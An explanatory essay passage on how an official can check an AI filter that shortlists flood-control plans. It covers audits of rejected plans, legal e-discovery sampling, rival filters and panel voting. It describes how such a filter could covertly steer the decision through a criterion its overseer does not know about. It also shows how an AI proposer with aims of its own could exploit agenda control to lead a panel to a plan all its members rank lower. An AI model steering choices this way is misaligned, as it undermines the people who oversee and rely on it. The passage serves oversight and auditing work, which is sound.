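Here the filter's share of the selection differs from its share of the steering. The filter narrows the set by 10 bits, but only one of those bits determines whether the market survives. If she had written a rule that the market must stay, she would have supplied that bit, and the filter could still have done the rest of the selection, including nearly all of the work of finding a good plan.

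### When the larger share becomes control

The AI's filter therefore steers the outcome under three conditions. Its criterion must differ from the official's on something she cares about. She must not know about the difference, because otherwise she could rewrite the criterion. And she must have no other source of options, since a colleague's plan that keeps the market would show her what the shortlist lacks.

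None of these conditions is about how much of the selection the filter does. A large share makes the second and third more likely to hold, because someone who sees ten plans out of 10,000 knows little about the rest. But a filter can do 96% of the selecting without setting the aim if it applies the person's own standard, and a filter that does half can still remove the market from the options she sees.

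In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know that the setter wants to spend more, and they overspend anyway because they can neither replace the setter nor propose an alternative. The second condition matters for the official only because she controls her filter. A job applicant or a shopper who uses someone else's ranking is closer to the voters' position, and could be harmed by a bias even if everybody knows about it.

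The official can easily weaken the third condition by having her own engineers write one respectable plan before she opens the shortlist. That plan is her fallback, and in the setter model a better fallback reduces what the setter can get. Her engineers' plan would probably be worse than the AI's best plans in most respects, but she could read it in ten minutes and see that it keeps the market.

### Comparing the shortlist with random rejects

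In an *audit of rejects*, the official reads a random sample of the plans that the filter threw out. She might compare each of 100 rejects with a plan from the shortlist and record how often she prefers the shortlisted plan. The margin of error at 95% confidence is at most about 10 percentage points, since 1.96 × √(0.25/100) is 0.098.

That is enough to tell a useless filter from a good one. The table uses the earlier model, in which plan values follow a bell curve and the filter lets through ten of 10,000 plans. The last column assumes she picks the better of two random plans 75% of the time.

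| Filter's correlation with true value | Shortlisted plan beats a random reject, no errors | The same, accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 89% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 95% |

If the shortlist wins 55 of 100 comparisons, she should get a new filter. If it wins 89, the filter is probably useful, though she can't tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.8. Reading 100 rejects at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is half the time she had set aside for the whole decision.

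But a high win rate doesn't show that the filter shares her aims. In the market example with a bonus of 1, the shortlist wins about 99% of comparisons with random rejects, even by her own standard, which counts the loss of the market. The filter picked plans so good in other ways that they beat nearly everything in the pile, including nearly all the plans that keep the market.

She could catch this bias by tallying features as she reads. About 50 of the 100 rejected plans keep the market, but none of the ten shortlisted plans do. A random draw would produce such a shortlist about once in a thousand tries, so the filter must be favouring demolition or something that goes with it. Reading twenty of the rejected plans would be enough to make the contrast obvious, and would take a little over three hours.

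The tally works only for features that she thinks to record and that the plans disclose. If the plans never mention the water level in the village downstream, the tally can't show whether the rejected plans would affect it differently from the shortlisted ones.

### What a clean sample of 100 rules out

A stricter test is whether any of the rejects is better than the plan she chose. Suppose she reads 100 of them, judges every one correctly and finds none better. If 3% of all the rejects were better, the chance of this result would still be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, as many as 3% of the rejects could be better than her plan, or 300 in 10,000.

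To bring the limit down to ten plans in 10,000, she would have to spend 500 hours reading about 3,000 rejects without finding a better one. A random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including any one outstanding plan, like the one that reopened the old canal.

Finding no better plan in a sample of rejects is weak evidence about even an ordinary filter. If the filter's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true value and the official judges perfectly, she chooses a plan 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 60 plans in the full set are better. An audit of 100 rejects misses all of them 54% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, only about two plans are better, and the audit misses both 98% of the time. The win rate distinguishes these two filters much more clearly.

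Real judgments also produce false alarms. If she wrongly prefers one in 20 of the rejected plans that are actually worse, she will find about five "better" plans in every 100 and almost never find none. She would have to reread those five, preferably with a colleague who doesn't know which pile they came from.

### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

American courts have argued over audits like this for years. In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the case. A large company may have millions of documents to search, so its lawyers use software to discard most of them. The other side never sees the discarded documents and has good reason to suspect that some were relevant.

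In *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dealt with such a dispute in a case about the price of a drug for infant seizures. The drug company planned to filter its files by keyword and offered to discuss gaps if the plaintiffs had reason to believe something was missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discarded documents, which lawyers call the null set. The share of the null set that is relevant is the *elusion* rate.

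Johnston ordered the sample, with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which by the usual formula means reading about 2,400 documents. He noted that random sampling was already part of AI-assisted review and saw no reason it couldn't also check a keyword search. The company objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it. The stakes were high, and the company held nearly all of the relevant information. Any relevant documents in the sample had to go to the plaintiffs, and the two sides would then discuss whether to search further.

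The arithmetic for a clean sample also applies here. If lawyers check 2,400 discarded documents and find none relevant, up to 0.12% of all the discards could still be relevant, or about 5,000 in a pile of four million. That may be tolerable in a lawsuit, where the aim is to hand over most of the relevant documents and courts don't require perfection. But the official wants one excellent plan, and it could be among a similar number of good plans that the sample missed.

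A fixed sample size doesn't suit every case either. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from a professional body for discovery specialists, calculates the size from the number of relevant documents found, the number discarded, the target share to find and the expected elusion rate. Suppose a company discards four million documents and must find 80% of the relevant ones. If it has found 250,000, it can miss at most 62,500, or 1.6% of the discards. If it has found only 25,000, the limit falls to 0.16%, and a margin of 2 points is far too coarse to check that.

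#### Losses outside the discard pile

Relevant documents also get lost outside the pile of unread discards. In a common kind of AI-assisted review, the software ranks documents, lawyers read those at the top, and their decisions train the software further. If a lawyer wrongly marks a document as irrelevant, it drops out without entering the pile of unread discards.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Lawyers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and have not read the other four million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so the review seems to have found 76% of all the relevant documents. But samples of the documents that lawyers did read show that 25,000 of those marked relevant were not, and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant, so the true figure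 is 37%.

The author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks, but a real test shows the same effect. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while 24 people working with older ranking software found 64%. According to Forrest's article, a sample of the documents the older software discarded had contained nothing relevant, so the software's own figure for the share found was 100%.

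Courts have started to require wider samples. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes an April 2025 ruling by a New Jersey judge on how the company Express Scripts should check its AI filter in a case about insulin prices. The judge rejected a check based only on the discarded documents. She required the company to follow the procedure that Gilbert set out in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) for an antitrust case about chickens. That procedure samples 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unread ones. In another lawsuit, the two sides were still arguing over how to check a filter when they filed their *Joint Status Report* in July 2026.

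The official should sample every stage at which plans drop out, including the cuts that people make. If junior colleagues reduced the AI's 200 favourites to 20, she should also look at some of the 180 they rejected. Unlike parties in legal discovery, she has no opponent who gains from finding mistakes in the filter. She also can't read a sample of 3,000 plans, which would take about 15 times as long as she has for the whole decision.

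### Writing rules and comparing filters

She may get more from her time by reading some plans before the filter runs. A random sample of 20 takes a little over three hours to read and shows her how the plans differ. If one plan in ten has an objectionable feature, the sample has an 88% chance of including it, and she can then write a rule against it that applies to all 10,000 plans. If only one plan in a hundred has the feature, the chance falls to 18%, and she can't write a rule against something she has never thought of.

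A rule can also fail to capture what she meant. For example, "The market must stay" might let through a plan that keeps the building but evicts the traders. She would need to read only a few of the surviving plans to find out. Preference models trained on her comparisons can capture some criteria that she can't put into words, but they miss whatever she overlooks.

She could also run two filters that different teams built from different data. If only one favours demolishing the market, the difference between their shortlists will be obvious before she compares any pair of plans. In the setter model's terms, the second filter ends the first one's monopoly. Romer and Rosenthal asked whether competition for the setter's position would bring the result back to what the typical voter wants, but left the question open.

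If the two shortlists look equally reasonable, she can compare plans from one with plans from the other. But 100 comparisons are likely to reveal a winner only if one list wins about two-thirds of them, so she won't be able to tell moderately different filters apart. The city also has to pay for a second filter. And two filters can share a bias if both learned from similar text or the same old planning decisions, which would make their agreement falsely reassuring.

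### Reserving places for random plans

Giving two of the ten shortlist places to random rejects makes the official's final choice only slightly worse. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.7, an official who makes no mistakes loses about 0.04 standard deviations by choosing from the filter's top eight instead of its top ten.

In a single decision, two random plans reveal little about the filter, because there is only a 2% chance that they include one from the top 1%. But if half of all plans keep the market, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two does, which is enough to prompt a question. The main benefit comes from repetition, since an office that makes 50 such decisions with the same filter will have checked 100 rejects without setting aside time for an audit.

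The places should be unmarked, so that readers don't dismiss the random plans on sight. Most of those plans will be mediocre, though, and experienced readers may soon learn to spot them. Like any small sample, the random plans will almost never include a rare excellent one.

### Asking more people

Twenty people who each make 100 comparisons supply 2,000 judgments and spend about 660 hours reading in total. Their independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but they all read the same shortlist, so if every plan on it demolishes the market, the plan they choose will too.

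The Habermas machine is an AI system that helps groups find statements they can agree on. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the AI writes 16 statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and keeps the winner. It does this four times, and the members vote only on the four winners. The predictions cut 64 statements to four, which is 4 bits of selection, and the vote cuts four to one, which is 2 bits, so the predictions account for two-thirds of the selection measured in bits.

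Asking more people can bring in knowledge that the official lacks. If one resident in ten knows where the river goes beyond the district, a random panel of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Asking everyone on the panel for objections would bring out what that person knows, which a majority vote would ignore. Chooi and colleagues favour rules that give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group of 30% can block an option if its members all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. For a fixed list of options, finding one that no group can block takes a number of comparisons proportional to the number of people times the number of options.

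Panels also have a weakness that a single consistent person doesn't. Take three officials and four plans, W, X, Y and Z:

| Official | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| First | Z, W, X, Y |
| Second | X, Y, Z, W |
| Third | Y, Z, W, X |

Suppose Z is the current plan and someone who wants W controls the proposals. That person first proposes Y, which beats Z by two votes to one. X then beats Y, and W beats X, by the same margin. The panel ends up with W, although all three officials prefer Z to W.

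The example comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022). The paper proves that even voters who foresee where the votes are leading end up with the setter's favourite plan if the setter can adapt each proposal to the previous vote and has enough rounds before a deadline. In the example, three rounds are enough. The result requires that for every plan except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. In the standard model of voting over policies, that is almost always true when the policies differ in three or more dimensions, as flood plans easily do.

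An AI that drafts a new proposal after each vote has the flexibility the proof requires. It would also need an aim of its own and good predictions of the votes. The panel could protect itself by putting all four plans side by side, where everyone would see that Z beats W.

### Spending judgments where they change the decision

The last way to stretch the budget is to ask people about parts of a plan instead of whole plans. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study decisions that break down into a fixed list of factors. An AI scores every factor and a person judges only a few. The problem is to choose which ones. In the simplest version of their answer, the value of asking about a factor is

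(effect of the person's judgment on the outcome)² × (variation in that judgment that the AI's scores don't predict)

An AI that always scores novelty two points too high does little damage under this formula, because a constant error is easy to correct. If the AI gives every paper the same novelty score, only the person's judgments can distinguish the papers on novelty.

They tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2019 and 2021, each judged on ten aspects such as clarity, originality and the strength of the evidence. They tried to predict each paper's average review score on a ten-point scale. With scores from the model GPT-5-mini alone, the typical error was about 0.70. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced it to 0.475, slightly better than the 0.481 they got from human judgments on all ten. The best three were the evidence for the paper's claims, its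 originality and its significance. Having people judge the aspects where the AI was most likely to disagree with them worked noticeably worse.

These results are probably optimistic. A language model extracted the human judgments of single aspects from the same reviews whose scores the method had to predict, and nobody asked the reviewers about those aspects directly. When Tan and colleagues predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still recovered about 90% of the improvement available from all ten.

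If the official judged 20 flood plans on three aspects each, she would make 60 small judgments instead of 200. It's uncertain whether this would save time, because she would still have to read the plans, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that their method saves hours. The method could help more if she sent each aspect to a different specialist.

The rule never selected ethics and social impact for a person to judge. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human judgments on it hardly varied and the formula gave it almost no value. If the strength of the evidence had an effect of 0.5 and an unpredicted variance of 1, its value would be 0.25. A rare but serious harm with an effect of 2 and an unpredicted variance of only 0.02 would have a value of 0.08. The rule would select the strength of the evidence over the harm, even though the harm matters four times as much when it occurs.

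The flooded village is a harm of this kind. If few past reviews of flood plans mentioned places downstream, a rule trained on them would leave the AI to judge the effects there. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which factors a person must always judge. Requiring this for ethics added one question per paper and made almost no difference to accuracy. They also recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review, and asking people for their judgment before showing them the AI's reasons.

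Someone still has to put the factor on the list. If "effects downstream" isn't there, the official won't look at them, whatever rule she uses to divide her attention. Checking a sample of rejected plans won't reveal them if the plans don't mention the water level, and a second filter that learned from the same files won't either. She might hear about them from an engineer who asks where the water goes, or from someone who lives in the village.
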